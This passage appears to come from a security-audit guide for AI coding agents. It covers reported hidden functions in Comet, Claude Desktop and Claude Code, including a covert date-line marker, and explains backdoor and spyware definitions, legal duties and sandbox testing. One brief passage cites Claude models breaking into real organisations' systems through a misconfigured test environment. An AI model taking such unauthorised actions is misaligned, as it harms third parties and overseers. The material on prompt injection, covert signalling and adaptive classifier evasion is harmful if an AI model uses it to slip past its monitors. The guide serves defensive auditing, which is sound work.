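Nobody can fully audit a program that changes almost daily. A company could adopt one version every two weeks and compare each with the one it adopted before. For Claude Code between June and November, this would have meant 11 comparisons instead of 147. The company would miss functions that were added and removed between its chosen versions, but those functions would never have run on its machines.

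For each candidate version, the auditor can work through these steps:

1. Save the old and new installers, their fingerprints, the settings received from servers, and the exact commit of every plugin.
2. Compare the release notes, documentation and lists of settings, and note every default that has changed.
3. Compare the installed files. Look for new programs, libraries, network addresses, tool descriptions and built-in instructions to the model.
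4. Run both versions on the same tasks in a disposable environment, with the same account and settings. Monitor both from outside, including at start-up and during an idle night.
5. Update the inventory and recalculate effective authority.
6. Decide whether the changes need a fresh review, and record the reason.

The third step includes libraries because of cases like OpenCode. Its developers added a visible check to their own code, but Pillar said the crucial repair was a newer version of a library. The fourth step needs both versions because the old recording may have been made when the server sent different settings.

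The following changes should delay adoption until someone has reviewed them:

| Change | What to review |
|---|---|
| A new network destination or automatic request | What the program sends, who receives it, and whether the user can stop it |
| A new permission, or a tool with wider reach | The combinations it creates with existing capabilities |
| A new helper program, MCP server or library | The helper's own access and who controls its updates |
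| A new default-on setting | Whether the task needs it and whether switching it off works |
| A new way to control the agent remotely | Who can use it, and from where |
| A change to the updater, its signing keys or the owner of a plugin | Whether the company still trusts the new update controller |

A change to the model's built-in instructions needs a smaller test. Tech Dev Notes lists reworded instructions in Claude Code 2.1.179, including some about restrictions in its planning mode. Such changes could affect which tools the model chooses, so the auditor should repeat the tests in which tools fail. Fixes to scrolling or colours need only a new entry in the version record, if the comparison finds no other changes.

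Security fixes also call for a review of earlier activity. Claude Code Changelog's *v2.1.69* (2026) lists a fix for a fault that silently enabled every MCP server in a project's configuration on first run. Updating prevents a recurrence but does not show which servers had already started. An administrator would have to check the logs from before the update and replace any credentials those servers could have read.

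A new plugin, a login to another service or a change to server settings should also prompt a review, even if the version stays the same. The auditor can automate much of this by recording the settings and plugin fingerprints every day and sending an alert when they differ from the reviewed copy. The recorder should run under a separate account.

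## Three undisclosed functions found in AI tools

Between November 2025 and June 2026, outsiders reported three functions that their vendors had documented poorly or not at all. One was in Comet, a web browser from the AI search company Perplexity, and the other two were in Anthropic's Claude Desktop and Claude Code. All three were on by default. Critics called the Anthropic functions "spyware" or a "backdoor". The next section examines those labels and the legal claims.

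### Comet: built-in extensions that could run commands

Browsers normally stop web pages and extensions (small add-on programs) from running commands on the computer, so a hostile page cannot open the user's files. On 19 November 2025, SquareX, which sells browser security software, reported that part of Comet was exempt from this limit.

SquareX's *Comet's MCP API Allows AI Browsers to Execute Local Commands* describes two extensions that the Comet browser installed by default. The first processed browser data and monitored Comet's built-in agent, and the second carried out the agent's tasks. Neither appeared on the page where users manage extensions, and users could not disable either. The second extension could also call an interface that ran any command on the user's computer.

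Only pages on perplexity.ai and its subdomains could communicate with these extensions, according to Help Net Security's *Security gap in Perplexity’s Comet browser exposed users to system-level attacks*. An ordinary hostile website had no direct access to the interface. But a dishonest Perplexity employee, or an intruder who took over a Perplexity page, could have sent commands to users' computers. In a demonstration, SquareX made Comet start ransomware, a program that locks files and demands payment. SquareX said it had no evidence that Perplexity was misusing the interface.

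Perplexity could already change what ran on users' computers by updating Comet, but the interface added a way to do so through web pages. An update normally needs the vendor's signature, but this method needed only a trusted page or extension.

Perplexity's spokesperson, Jesse Dwyer, called the report "entirely false" in TechRadar's *Perplexity responds to Comet browser vulnerability claims, argues "fake news"*. He said anyone repeating the demonstration would have to turn on developer mode and install malware by hand. He also said Comet did ask for consent, because users who added a local MCP server specified the exact command it would run and had to confirm any further commands.

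Nishant Sharma, SquareX's head of security research, replied that his team had used developer mode only so that it could demonstrate the interface without breaking into Perplexity. He told Help Net Security that the researchers had not installed a local MCP server or needed to give any additional consent. He said the attack had worked on every copy of Comet for macOS and Windows. SquareX said that three outside researchers had repeated the attack, though neither news report names them.

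Dwyer's point about developer mode weakens the demonstration but not the main finding, since he confirmed that the interface existed and said Comet uses it to run MCP servers locally. Both accounts of consent could be accurate. Comet may have asked for consent on the screen where users add MCP servers, but let its own extension call the same interface without that screen. If so, Comet broke the rule of complete mediation, and the fix would be to put the consent check in the interface itself.

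After SquareX published its report, Perplexity disabled the interface in an unannounced update. A spokesperson later acknowledged the change and said it was a precaution in case the publicity led people to try new attacks. Sharma expected all agent functions that did not run local commands to keep working, which suggests that most of Comet's work had never needed to run them. Perplexity had not publicly documented the update when Help Net Security reported it, so users could not tell whether a later version might turn the interface back on.

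The companies also disagree about what happened before publication. SquareX said it notified Perplexity on 4 November and received no reply. Dwyer said Perplexity received only a link to a document it could not open, asked for access and heard nothing more.

### Claude Desktop: a connection prepared in advance

In April 2026, the security researcher Alexander Hanff reported that while debugging a program of his own, he had found a file from Anthropic in the folder of Brave, a browser made by another company. In That Privacy Guy's *Anthropic silently installed a spyware bridge on my machine*, he traced the file to Claude Desktop, Anthropic's app for using Claude on a personal computer.

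The file prepared a connection between the browser and one of Claude Desktop's helper programs. It used Native Messaging, a standard feature of Chrome and browsers built on the same code, which works as follows:

1. The app writes a small file into the browser's folder. In this case, the file named the helper program and three extensions that could start it.
2. Someone installs one of those extensions in the browser.
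3. The extension asks the browser to start the helper, and the browser does so because the file allows it.
4. The helper runs outside the browser's sandbox with the user's permissions, and exchanges messages with the extension.

On Hanff's computers, only step 1 had happened. He had never installed a Claude extension, so the connection was dormant.

Hanff then examined a second Mac and found identical files in the folders for Chrome, Edge, Brave, Arc, Vivaldi, Opera and Chromium. He writes that four of these browsers were not installed, but his list of installed programs includes only Brave and Chrome, which would make five. The oldest file dated from December 2025. Claude Desktop's logs recorded 31 completed installations of the files, and the app had last rewritten all seven on 16 April. Hanff concluded that it rewrote them at every launch, so any file a user deleted would soon reappear.

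Hanff's evidence that Claude Desktop wrote the files is strong. The app's log lists all seven browsers. macOS also marks each file to identify the program that wrote it, and he found the same mark on the log and on the two browser files he checked.

Claude Desktop created the connection without prompting Hanff for permission, and he found no mention of it in the app or in Anthropic's documentation. Anthropic had documented a separate connection for Claude Code, stating that its browser integration supported Chrome and Edge but not yet Brave, Arc or other related browsers. Claude Desktop nevertheless wrote its files for five browsers other than Chrome and Edge.

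Other people reproduced the finding. Malwarebytes' *Researcher claims Claude Desktop installs “spyware” on macOS* (2026) reported confirmations from users on Mastodon, Reddit and LinkedIn. eWeek's *Claude Desktop’s Silent Browser Link Sparks Privacy Concerns* (2026) reported that Noah Kenney of Digital 520 also validated it but disagreed with the label "spyware". Most of the detailed checks were on Macs, and neither publication could say what the app did on Windows or Linux.

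The size of the risk is less certain. Hanff argued that if an attacker took over one of the three extensions, the prepared connection would save them a step. He also cited Anthropic's tests of its Chrome extension, in which prompt injection succeeded 23.6% of the time without defences and 11.2% with them. His estimate that an attack would work roughly one time in four reflects the rate without defences. With them, the rate is closer to one in nine. Both figures are for the Chrome extension, which many Claude Desktop users may never have installed.

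What the connection could do is also unclear. Hanff listed abilities such as using websites where the user is logged in, reading pages and filling in forms, but he took these from the documentation for Claude Code's browser integration. Malwarebytes noted that Anthropic had published no detailed specification of the Claude Desktop connection. It agreed with Hanff that the app gave attackers more to exploit, but stressed that the connection did nothing without a matching extension.

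Malwarebytes found no response from Anthropic and asked the company for one. On 27 April, eWeek reported that Anthropic had still not commented publicly and that users would have to uninstall the app to keep the files from returning.

Hanff proposed that Claude Desktop create the connection only after the user installs the extension, and only in that browser, which would follow least privilege. He also wrote that the app should list its connections in the settings and let users revoke them permanently.

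### Claude Code: a marker in the date line

Claude Code normally sends its requests to Anthropic's server, but users can set a different address. Companies use this setting for their own gateways, and resellers can use it to provide access in countries that Anthropic does not serve. For about three months in 2026, Claude Code checked these custom addresses and recorded the results in the sentence of its prompt that gives the current date, which normally took the form "Today's date is 2026-06-30".

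Thereallo, in *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests*, published the relevant code from version 2.1.196. If the custom address was not Anthropic's own, the program checked:

- whether the computer's time zone was Shanghai or Urumqi
- whether the server's name matched a list of domains
- whether the server's name contained any of 11 keywords, such as "deepseek", associated with Chinese AI labs

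If the time zone matched, the program replaced the hyphens in the date with slashes. The other two checks determined which of four nearly identical characters it used as the apostrophe in "Today's":

| Server name | Apostrophe | Unicode number |
|---|---|---|
| No match | Ordinary apostrophe | U+0027 |
| Listed domain only | Right single quotation mark | U+2019 |
| Keyword only | Modifier letter apostrophe | U+02BC |
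| Listed domain and keyword | Modifier letter prime | U+02B9 |

Four possible apostrophes and two possible separators give eight combinations, so the date line carried 3 bits, one for each check. Suppose a developer in Shanghai used a server at moonshot.ai, the address of the Chinese lab Moonshot AI. All three checks would match, and the line would become "Todayʹs date is 2026/06/30". A developer in Shanghai who used Anthropic's own address would send the ordinary line, as would a company in Berlin whose gateway matched neither list.

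*Anthropic 回应 Claude Code 暗藏代码检测中国用户* (杨, 2026) reports that the domain list had 147 entries. They included domains of Chinese technology companies, AI labs and many services that relay access to Claude. Thereallo's extract also shows the entry "cn", which matched every address ending in .cn.

Claude Code stored both lists in scrambled form. Each byte had been combined with the number 91 using an operation called XOR, and the result was stored as ordinary-looking text. A search of the program file for "baidu" would have found nothing, but anyone who found the function that unscrambled the lists could read them immediately.

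The marked line went to the custom server with the rest of the prompt, and could reach Anthropic only if that server forwarded it. Anthropic may have put the marker in the prompt because a reseller could easily remove a separate tracking field, but has to pass on the prompt for the service to work. Thereallo assumed that Anthropic's servers read the marker on arrival. *Claude Code Backdoor, Hidden Tracker, What the Prompt Steganography Actually Did*, an account by the security vendor Penligent, notes that Anthropic had not published a technical post-mortem.

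Reddit user LegitMichel777 first reported the function. According to KOCPC, a Taiwanese technology site relaying a Cybernews article, the user examined the program's code after noticing that Claude Code disabled remote control when a proxy was in use. The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* reports that the Reddit post traced the check to version 2.1.91, released on 2 April. The release notes for that version did not mention the check. If Anthropic skipped no version numbers, 106 versions contained the function.

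Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code at Anthropic, confirmed the function on X on 1 July. He called it "an experiment we launched in March", intended to prevent account abuse by unauthorised resellers and to protect against distillation. He wrote that the team had since introduced stronger protections, had been meaning to remove the check for some time, and would do so in the next day's release. The March date he gave is earlier than the April release, so either an earlier version also contained the check or he was counting from when the work began.

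Thereallo considered the aim reasonable but objected to the method, arguing that the check would mostly catch developers with unusual but legitimate setups because anyone determined to avoid it could do so easily. Thereallo would have preferred a documented data field and an entry in the release notes.

Secrecy had a practical purpose, because a reseller who knew about the marker could remove it. However, Anthropic could have told users that Claude Code checked for resellers without publishing the domain list or explaining the marker. Users with custom addresses would then have known that the program was examining their settings.

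### Alibaba's ban and China's official warning

On 2 July, the Chinese technology company Alibaba told its employees they could not use Claude Code at work from 10 July. Shen (2026), in *Alibaba bans staff from using Claude Code over Anthropic spyware concerns*, quotes an internal notice that listed the program as "high-risk software with security vulnerabilities". Alibaba owns Shen's newspaper, the South China Morning Post. Alibaba recommended its own coding agent, Qoder, as a replacement, according to Business Today's *Alibaba tells employees to stop using Anthropic’s Claude Code*.

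The two companies were already in conflict. In June, Anthropic had told US senators that Alibaba was using distillation to copy Claude's abilities, according to Outlook Business' *Alibaba Bans Claude Code After Anthropic's 'Theft' Allegations*. Alibaba also had a competing product to promote, and its domains were on Claude Code's list. Anthropic had said that Chinese companies such as Alibaba were not eligible to use Claude, according to Huang's *China Says It Has Found Security Vulnerabilities in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. The ban therefore ended a use that Anthropic already prohibited.

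China's National Vulnerability Database, which the industry ministry runs, then issued an official warning on 8 July. CBS News' *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool* reports that the platform alleged Claude Code could send users' locations and "identity-related identifiers" to Anthropic without their consent. The warning listed versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196 as affected, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. The platform told users to uninstall these versions or upgrade to one without the code, and told organisations to monitor their network traffic more closely.

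The published code supports only part of this accusation. A time zone match roughly indicates location, and a server name match may point to an employer or a reseller, but the marker does not contain a name or account number. But Thereallo's extract shows that the same part of the prompt could include the user's email address in plain text, so Anthropic could have received the marker and the address together if the custom server forwarded both.

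Anthropic told AFP, in a report carried by The News, that the mechanism checked the device's time zone and whether a request went through a domain linked to an unsupported region or a "known problematic entity". The company also said that users in China were never supposed to have Claude Code (Chow, 2026, *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks*). *China Warns of "Backdoor" in Claude Code* (Bork) reports Anthropic's position that the code was a protection mechanism it has since removed. The Chinese warning is consistent with the removal, because it lists 2.1.196 as the last affected version and upgrading as a remedy.

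Anthropic's point about access explains why it wanted to detect these users, but not why it failed to disclose the check. The code would also have marked requests from a developer outside China whose employer used a server with a .cn address.

### How much power each function added

| | Comet | Claude Desktop | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| New power | Running any command | Linking an extension to a helper outside the browser's sandbox | None |
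| Needed for the function to have an effect | Instructions from a Perplexity page or a built-in extension | One of three extensions | A custom server address |
| Where an auditor could find it | The browser's built-in extensions | Files in browser folders and the app's log | The program's code and the exact characters of the prompt |

Comet's interface was by far the most powerful of the three. With it, the program's effective authority includes running commands, although users expect the program to work only with web pages.

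Claude Desktop's files allow a browser extension, once installed, to start a program outside the browser. An auditor should record the files even if no extension is installed, because otherwise someone who later reviews the extension may not realise it can do this.

The Claude Code marker does not change the calculation, because it gave the program no new ability. It matters because of what a vendor did with a program that already had broad access. Thereallo wrote that hiding the signal made Anthropic's other privacy claims harder to believe.

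Public reaction was not proportional to how much power each function had. The 3-bit marker led to a government warning and a ban at a major company, and the dispute over distillation probably contributed to both.

The marker was also the hardest of the three to detect from outside. Recording the files that Claude Desktop writes at launch would have revealed its browser connections. The traffic monitoring recommended in the Chinese warning could easily miss the marker, because Claude Code made no extra connection and sent an ordinary-looking date to a server the user had chosen. An auditor who didn't read the program's code would have had to run Claude Code with a custom address under two time zones and compare the prompts character by character to find it.

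## Classifying and responding to an undisclosed function

Critics called the Claude Code marker a "backdoor" and Claude Desktop's browser connection "spyware". A company can use the published definitions of both words to help decide whether it faces an emergency, a breach of trust or a gap in the documentation.

### What the categories mean

MITRE, a US non-profit, maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a numbered list of types of software flaw that includes hidden functionality (*CWE-912*) and insecure defaults (*CWE-1188*). The US standards agency NIST collects definitions of terms such as *backdoor* and *spyware* from government publications. Microsoft publishes the criteria it uses to classify Windows software, and Google's *Unwanted Software Policy* sets similar rules for software on the web.

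| Category | Keeper | Definition in short | What it turns on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden functionality (CWE-912) | MITRE | A function that is undocumented, outside the specification and not reachable through an obvious interface | Visibility, whatever the intent |
| Insecure default (CWE-1188) | MITRE | An unsafe default that the vendor expects an installer or administrator to change | Effect |
| Backdoor | NIST | An undocumented way into a computer system, or a malicious program that listens for commands | Effect in the first version, intent in the second |
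| Spyware | NIST | Software that secretly gathers information, or malware intended to violate privacy | Effect and secrecy in the first version, intent in the second |
| Unwanted software | Microsoft, Google | Software that denies users notice, consent, control or easy removal | Effect on the user's choices |
| Undocumented telemetry | None | Data about use or surroundings that a program sends without documentation | Effect |

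Hidden functionality is the broadest category. MITRE includes shortcuts that make maintenance cheaper and games that programmers hide in products, because any extra code gives attackers more to exploit. One of its examples is a wireless access point whose manual listed a web page as the only way to configure it, although it also ran an undisclosed remote-login service by default.

The insecure-default category covers only settings that someone is supposed to change. MITRE explains that developers often leave a product's default settings open so that it works immediately, and assume an administrator will tighten them later. Comet's users could not disable its built-in extensions, so that case fits the hidden-functionality category better.

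Definitions of "backdoor" differ on intent. The National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary* reproduces one from the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a US advisory body, that requires an intentionally designed vulnerability. Microsoft treats a backdoor as malware that gives malicious hackers remote control. But all the definitions require access or a way around security controls, so a function that only sends data out does not qualify. NIST's *Glossary* warns against treating its entries as official or preferred definitions, so anyone who uses the word should say which meaning applies.

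One of NIST's definitions of spyware covers a program, embedded in an application, that collects information and periodically reports to its home site without the user's knowledge. The Claude Code marker nearly fits this definition, although it reached Anthropic only if the user's chosen server forwarded it. Claude Desktop's dormant files collected nothing, so Malwarebytes considered the label "spyware" unfair. Hanff's own fuller description of them was a dormant "spyware capability".

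The criteria for unwanted software fit Claude Desktop better. Google expects a program to disclose its principal functions and any changes to system settings, and Microsoft objects to software that installs or reinstalls other software without consent. Claude Desktop wrote its files without asking and restored them after deletion. The objection about undisclosed changes would remain even if a vendor replied, as it could, that a small configuration file is not separate software.

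There is no standard definition of undocumented telemetry. The software developer Schmalbach contrasts the Claude Code marker with normal telemetry, which has a name, a defined format and a policy governing it. Penligent adds that an administrator can find and block a named field. Anthropic documented a switch that turns off its ordinary usage data, but Penligent found no public statement on whether it also turned off the marker.

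### Six questions

An auditor usually can't establish a vendor's motive, but can answer these questions from the program, its documentation and a test machine:

1. **Was it disclosed?** The documentation should explain what the function does, in a place its users would look.
2. **Was it default-on?** If so, it may affect people who never chose it.
3. **Can the user switch it off?** The auditor should check that it stays off after a restart and an update.
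4. **Was it made hard to find?** Scrambled code or a disguised signal is evidence of concealment. Missing documentation alone is not.
5. **Who can trigger it?** The answer should include anyone who could take over an authorised website, extension or server.
6. **What could it reach if misused?** This requires the effective-authority calculation, because a small function may give access to a powerful one.

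The first four answers show how far the vendor failed to inform users and give them control, and the last two determine how urgently a company should contain the function.

| Question | Comet | Claude Desktop | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed? | Partly. Users could add MCP servers, but were not told that built-in extensions could use the same interface | No | No |
| Default-on? | Yes | Yes | Yes, but active only with a custom server address |
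| Can the user switch it off? | No | Only by uninstalling the app | No documented switch |
| Made hard to find? | Yes, the extensions page omitted the extensions | Not clearly. The app's log named every browser | Yes, through scrambled lists and lookalike characters |
| Who can trigger it? | Perplexity's pages and extensions, or someone who takes one over | Any of three extensions, once installed | The program itself |
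| Reach if misused? | Any command the user can run | A helper with the user's permissions, and possibly logged-in websites | Three bits about the server and time zone |
| Best description | Hidden functionality, and a backdoor in NIST's broad sense | Hidden functionality that breaks rules for unwanted software | Concealed, undocumented telemetry |

Comet needed the fastest response because someone who took over one trusted page could have run commands on many computers. An administrator could leave Claude Desktop's files in place for a few days on a machine without the extensions, but would still want to stop the app from recreating them after removal. The Claude Code marker needed little emergency containment, although a company might reasonably have stopped using the program while reconsidering how far to trust the vendor.

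### The dispute over severity

Some analysts rate a function by what it did, and on this view the Claude Code marker was minor. Penligent found no evidence that it ran commands, bypassed a login, stole credentials or uploaded files, and called it a "covert classification channel". The marker gave Anthropic no new power over anyone's computer. Using "backdoor" for both this marker and Comet's command interface would leave responders unable to tell which to deal with first.

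Others hold that concealing a function in a program with broad access lowers trust in everything else the program does. A customer cannot inspect most of what a coding agent does and has to rely partly on the vendor's description. If the vendor deliberately omitted one function, the description is weaker evidence about all the others. The researcher who exposed the marker called it a "serious breach of user trust", according to an Ars Technica report quoted in eDiscovery Today's *Anthropic’s Anti-Surveillance Stance Rings Hollow with Secret Claude Tracker Discovery* (2026).

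An invented calculation shows where the two sides differ. Suppose a customer believes that 5% of vendors habitually conceal functions, and that an inspection would find one in 40% of their products but in only 1% of other vendors' products. After such a discovery, the chance that this vendor is a habitual concealer is:

(0.05 × 0.40) ÷ (0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 68%

The formula does not include the size of the hidden function, so even three bits can justify a large loss of trust. But if otherwise candid vendors often hide anti-abuse checks, and an inspection would find one in 20% of their products, the same discovery raises the chance only from 5% to about 10%. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how unusual such concealment is, which no survey seems to have measured.

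The vendor's best defence is that anti-abuse measures fail once disclosed, leaving honest customers to bear the burden of the abuse. Penligent accepts that publishing detailed detection rules can help people evade them. Anthropic had said the marker was meant to counter abuse, but this argument about disclosure is Penligent's.

The argument for secrecy is stronger for checks on a vendor's own servers, such as counting suspicious requests, than for code on a customer's computer, which determined resellers can also read. Penligent points out that keeping such code secret then mostly harms legitimate users.

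A company can separately record how much harm an undisclosed function could do and how far the vendor's statements still count as evidence. The Claude Code marker would score low on harm, but it would justify checking the vendor's other declarations by observing what the software does.

### What happened in older cases

In an early precedent, the Windows specialist Mark Russinovich reported in October 2005 that some Sony BMG music discs installed copy-protection software that hid itself from the operating system. Criminals soon used this software to hide malware. Sony BMG recalled the discs in November, and Microsoft updated its security tools to remove the hiding component. Researchers at Princeton University found that Sony BMG's own web-based removal tool opened a new security hole.

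Under a settlement the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced in January 2007, Sony BMG had to disclose such software, obtain consent before installing it and provide a way to remove it. It also had to exchange the discs and pay up to $150 to customers whose computers were damaged when they tried to remove the software. The legitimate aim of protecting music from copying did not excuse the hidden installation.

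In 2014, Lenovo began selling laptops with preinstalled advertising software from Superfish. The software added its own certificate to Windows so that it could read encrypted web traffic and insert advertisements. Every affected laptop used the same private key, so anyone who extracted it from one could impersonate secure websites to the others. Uninstalling the software in the ordinary way left the certificate behind. After public criticism in February 2015, Lenovo released a removal tool, and Microsoft updated its antivirus program to remove both the software and the certificate.

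Lenovo settled with the FTC and 32 US states in 2017. It paid the states $3.5 million and agreed to obtain consent before preinstalling software of this kind. It also had to run a 20-year security programme for preinstalled software, with outside assessments.

Zoom's local web server is the closest precedent for Comet and Claude Desktop. In July 2019, the researcher Jonathan Leitschuh reported that Zoom's Mac app had installed a server that let a web page open a meeting without the browser's usual confirmation. The server stayed after users deleted the app, and could reinstall the app. Zoom first defended the server as a way to save users a click, then the next day released an update to remove it. Apple sent Macs an automatic update that removed the server even for people who no longer had Zoom.

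The FTC's complaint, announced in November 2020, covered the server and Zoom's claims about encryption. The final order, in 2021, required Zoom to have a security programme with regular outside assessments and to check that its updates would not interfere with other companies' security features. Writing a connection file into another company's browser raises a similar concern, although Claude Desktop used a standard browser feature, while Zoom bypassed a browser safeguard.

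In all three cases the vendor withdrew the function within weeks of the publicity, while the FTC's orders took more than a year. Operating-system makers could act faster than regulators because they could remove the software directly.

### Responding in order

The finder, the organisations using the program and the vendor have different tasks. If someone is already misusing the function, containment comes first.

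1. **Preserve evidence (finder).** Before updating, save the installer, its fingerprint, the settings, the logs and any files the function created. The vendor may remove the function in the next release, as Anthropic did with the marker. Hanff's audit in That Privacy Guy is a useful model because it includes file fingerprints, creation and modification times, and the helper program's digital signature.
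2. **Reproduce (finder).** Repeat the test on a clean machine, changing one condition at a time. The report should separate what the finder observed from what they inferred. As Penligent notes, code on a user's computer shows what the program sends but not what the vendor's server does with it.
3. **Report (finder).** Send the finding to the vendor's security contact, with a date for publication. The main facts belong in the message itself, because a vendor may be unable to open a linked document, as Perplexity said happened with SquareX's report. If the vendor does not answer, a national computer emergency response team can often help.
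4. **Contain (user organisation).** List the affected machines, then disable the function, move to a safe version or uninstall the program. Replace any credentials it could have exposed. For Claude Code, China's vulnerability platform also advised tighter limits on development tools' external network access, according to Reuters' *China asks users to update Claude Code over 'backdoor' security risk* (2026). Such limits would not have stopped the marker.
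5. **Assign an identifier (vendor or finder).** A CVE number lets scanners find affected versions, which they could not do after OpenCode's silent fix. The undisclosed service in the wireless access point has one, CVE-2022-3203, according to GCVE's *CWE 912*. A vendor may argue that an intended function is not a vulnerability, but it can still publish an advisory with the affected versions.
6. **Publish (vendor and finder).** Give the affected versions, the conditions that activate the function, the data or access involved and a way to check for it. Without such an account of the marker from Anthropic, customers had to rely on outsiders' work.
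7. **Remove (vendor).** Delete the function or replace it with a documented one that users can refuse. Existing users need attention too. Hanff proposed that Claude Desktop notify them at the next launch, list the connections already in place and offer to revoke them with one click.
8. **Verify removal (finder and user organisation).** Repeat the original test on a fresh installation and on an upgraded machine, because an upgrade may leave old files or certificates behind. If the code was malicious, GCVE's *CWE-506 Embedded Malicious Code* also recommends checking that no more of it remains, since one or two lines can hide a serious attack.

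Malwarebytes' *Claude Code’s hidden tracker was an “experiment,” says Anthropic* (2026) advises developers to record the versions and fingerprints of AI programs they use in sensitive environments. An organisation that already keeps these records can quickly tell which machines ran an affected version.

### What the law requires

The EU Cyber Resilience Act covers software sold in the EU, including programs that people install on their own computers. Its reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours, and a fuller notification within 72 hours, of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product or that a severe incident has affected the product's security. The final report on a vulnerability is due within 14 days after a fix becomes available, and the final report on an incident is due within a month of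 the fuller notification.

An undisclosed function does not trigger these duties just because it exists. For example, SquareX had no evidence that anyone was misusing Comet's interface, so a similar discovery today might not require a report. It would require one if an intruder had used the interface to run commands.

Most of the Act's other duties apply from 11 December 2027. Products must then have a secure default configuration, with an exception for some custom products for business customers, and must limit the ways attackers can reach them. Manufacturers must also publish information about vulnerabilities they have fixed, which would make silent security fixes much harder to defend, although they may delay publication in justified cases.

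Article 5(3) of the EU's ePrivacy Directive, which already applies through national laws, requires a company to inform users clearly and obtain their consent before storing information on their devices or reading information stored there. The main exceptions are for transmitting a communication and for storage or access that is strictly necessary to provide an online service the user explicitly requested. The rule covers all information, whether or not it is personal data.

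Hanff argues that Claude Desktop broke this rule by writing its connection files. In a demand to Anthropic published by That Privacy Guy, he also cited Article 337C of Malta's Criminal Code, which he said makes it a crime to install software without authorisation. His ePrivacy argument has some force, because a connection for an extension the user never installed is hard to call strictly necessary. Anthropic could answer that the user chose to install Claude Desktop and the files were part of it. A regulator or court would have to decide whether that choice covered files in other companies' browsers.

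The same article may also apply to the Claude Code marker, because the program read settings on the user's computer to produce it, but this case is less certain. Preventing abuse may be useful to the vendor, but the exception depends on what is necessary for the service the user requested. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed moving the rules for personal data on devices into the EU's general data protection law, so companies should check which text applies when they assess a case.

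In the United States, Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. An omission can be deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. A vendor can therefore break the law by hiding a function even if it meant no harm, but the FTC still has to prove that the omission mattered or that the injury was substantial.

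The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. It can order changes, as it did with Sony BMG, Lenovo and Zoom, and seek penalties if the company breaks the order. States can also act under their own laws. Texas sued Sony BMG under its anti-spyware law in November 2005, more than a year before the FTC announced its settlement.

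## Testing the controls and reaching a verdict

A control can appear in a settings file and still do nothing. The auditor has to attempt the actions the control should prevent from inside the boundary, and check the outcome from outside. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Claude models that broke into the systems of three real organisations because a misconfigured test environment had live internet access. Anthropic and its partner had believed the environment was offline. A test connection from inside it would probably have revealed the mistake beforehand.

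### Testing from inside the boundary

OpenAI's guide for companies advises testing normal use as well as realistic failures. A connection to a forbidden server may fail because the network is down, so the auditor should confirm that a permitted connection works at the same time and that the forbidden server responds to requests sent from outside the boundary.

Most test requests should come from a fixed script that calls the agent's tools directly. If the auditor instead asks the model to open a private key and the model declines, the sandbox remains untested.

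| Test | How to run it | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden read | Put a harmless file outside the permitted folders and request it through every tool | No tool returns the contents |
| Forbidden write | Try to create a marker file outside the permitted folders and to change the agent's settings | Neither change exists when the auditor looks from another account |
| Forbidden connection | Run a server at an unlisted address and try to reach it by every route | Nothing arrives at the server |
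| Dummy secrets | Plant marked keys that open nothing, then give the agent ordinary and hostile tasks | No key leaves the boundary, and nobody tries to use one |
| Revocation | Send a harmless request every second, revoke the credential and note the last success | The delay is within the company's limit |
| Stopping | Stop the agent in the middle of a task and list what is still running | No process, scheduled job or remote session remains |

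The auditor should test every tool, including the file tool, the web tool and each MCP server, because a sandbox may cover only shell commands. The auditor should also repeat the tests in each working mode, and once with a sandbox component missing. In that last test, the program should refuse to start.

Each dummy secret should be different and sit in one place, such as an environment variable or a configuration file, so that if one turns up in recorded traffic, the auditor knows where the agent found it. A search of the traffic can miss an encoded secret, so the service that issued the dummy keys should also raise an alert when anyone tries to use one. The alerts should stay on after the test because a thief may wait before trying a key. To test a credential broker, the auditor can give it a dummy key and then search for that key in everything the agent can read, including any logs.

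Timing a revocation once can give a misleadingly good result. Suppose a service accepts each 15-minute token until it expires, whatever the broker does. If the auditor revokes access 14 minutes after the token was issued, the delay appears to be one minute. Revoking just after the server issues a new token shows the worst case of 15 minutes. The auditor should also check that the agent cannot obtain another token after revocation.

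Before stopping the agent, the auditor should have it start a background program, a scheduled job and a sub-agent, then check whether any remain afterwards. A list of the agent's descendants will miss scheduled jobs, because the operating system starts those itself. A second check after a restart can reveal programs that start again automatically.

### What a clean result proves

If a control fails with probability p in each trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence:

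highest plausible rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n

| Trials without a failure | True failure rate could be up to |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

After 100 trials without a failure, the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3%. At that rate, there is about a 95% chance that at least one of the next 100 attempts to get past the control would succeed. One failure in 100 trials raises the limit to 4.7%. If a boundary fails, however, the auditor should find and repair the cause, then restart the count.

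The trials also have to be independent. Ten attacks, each in ten wordings, may amount to little more than ten trials, in which case the rate could be as high as 26%. A firewall normally gives the same answer to the same request every time, so 100 identical requests count as one test. The formula is more useful for models and classifiers, whose answers vary. Aurelius and Vitruvius argue in *Secure Agentic AI* that because agents behave differently on every run, ongoing monitoring needs to supplement pass/fail tests.

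An adaptive attacker also breaks the assumption that future attempts will resemble the test attempts. Suppose a classifier misses one in every 1,000 possible wordings of a malicious request. An auditor who tries 300 wordings at random has a 74% chance of finding no failure. An attacker who can try 5,000 has a 99% chance of finding at least one that works. The attacker can then reuse that wording, so nearly all later attempts will succeed even though the classifier still misses only 0.1% of possible wordings. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues saw the same pattern when adaptive attackers defeated most of the published defences they tested.

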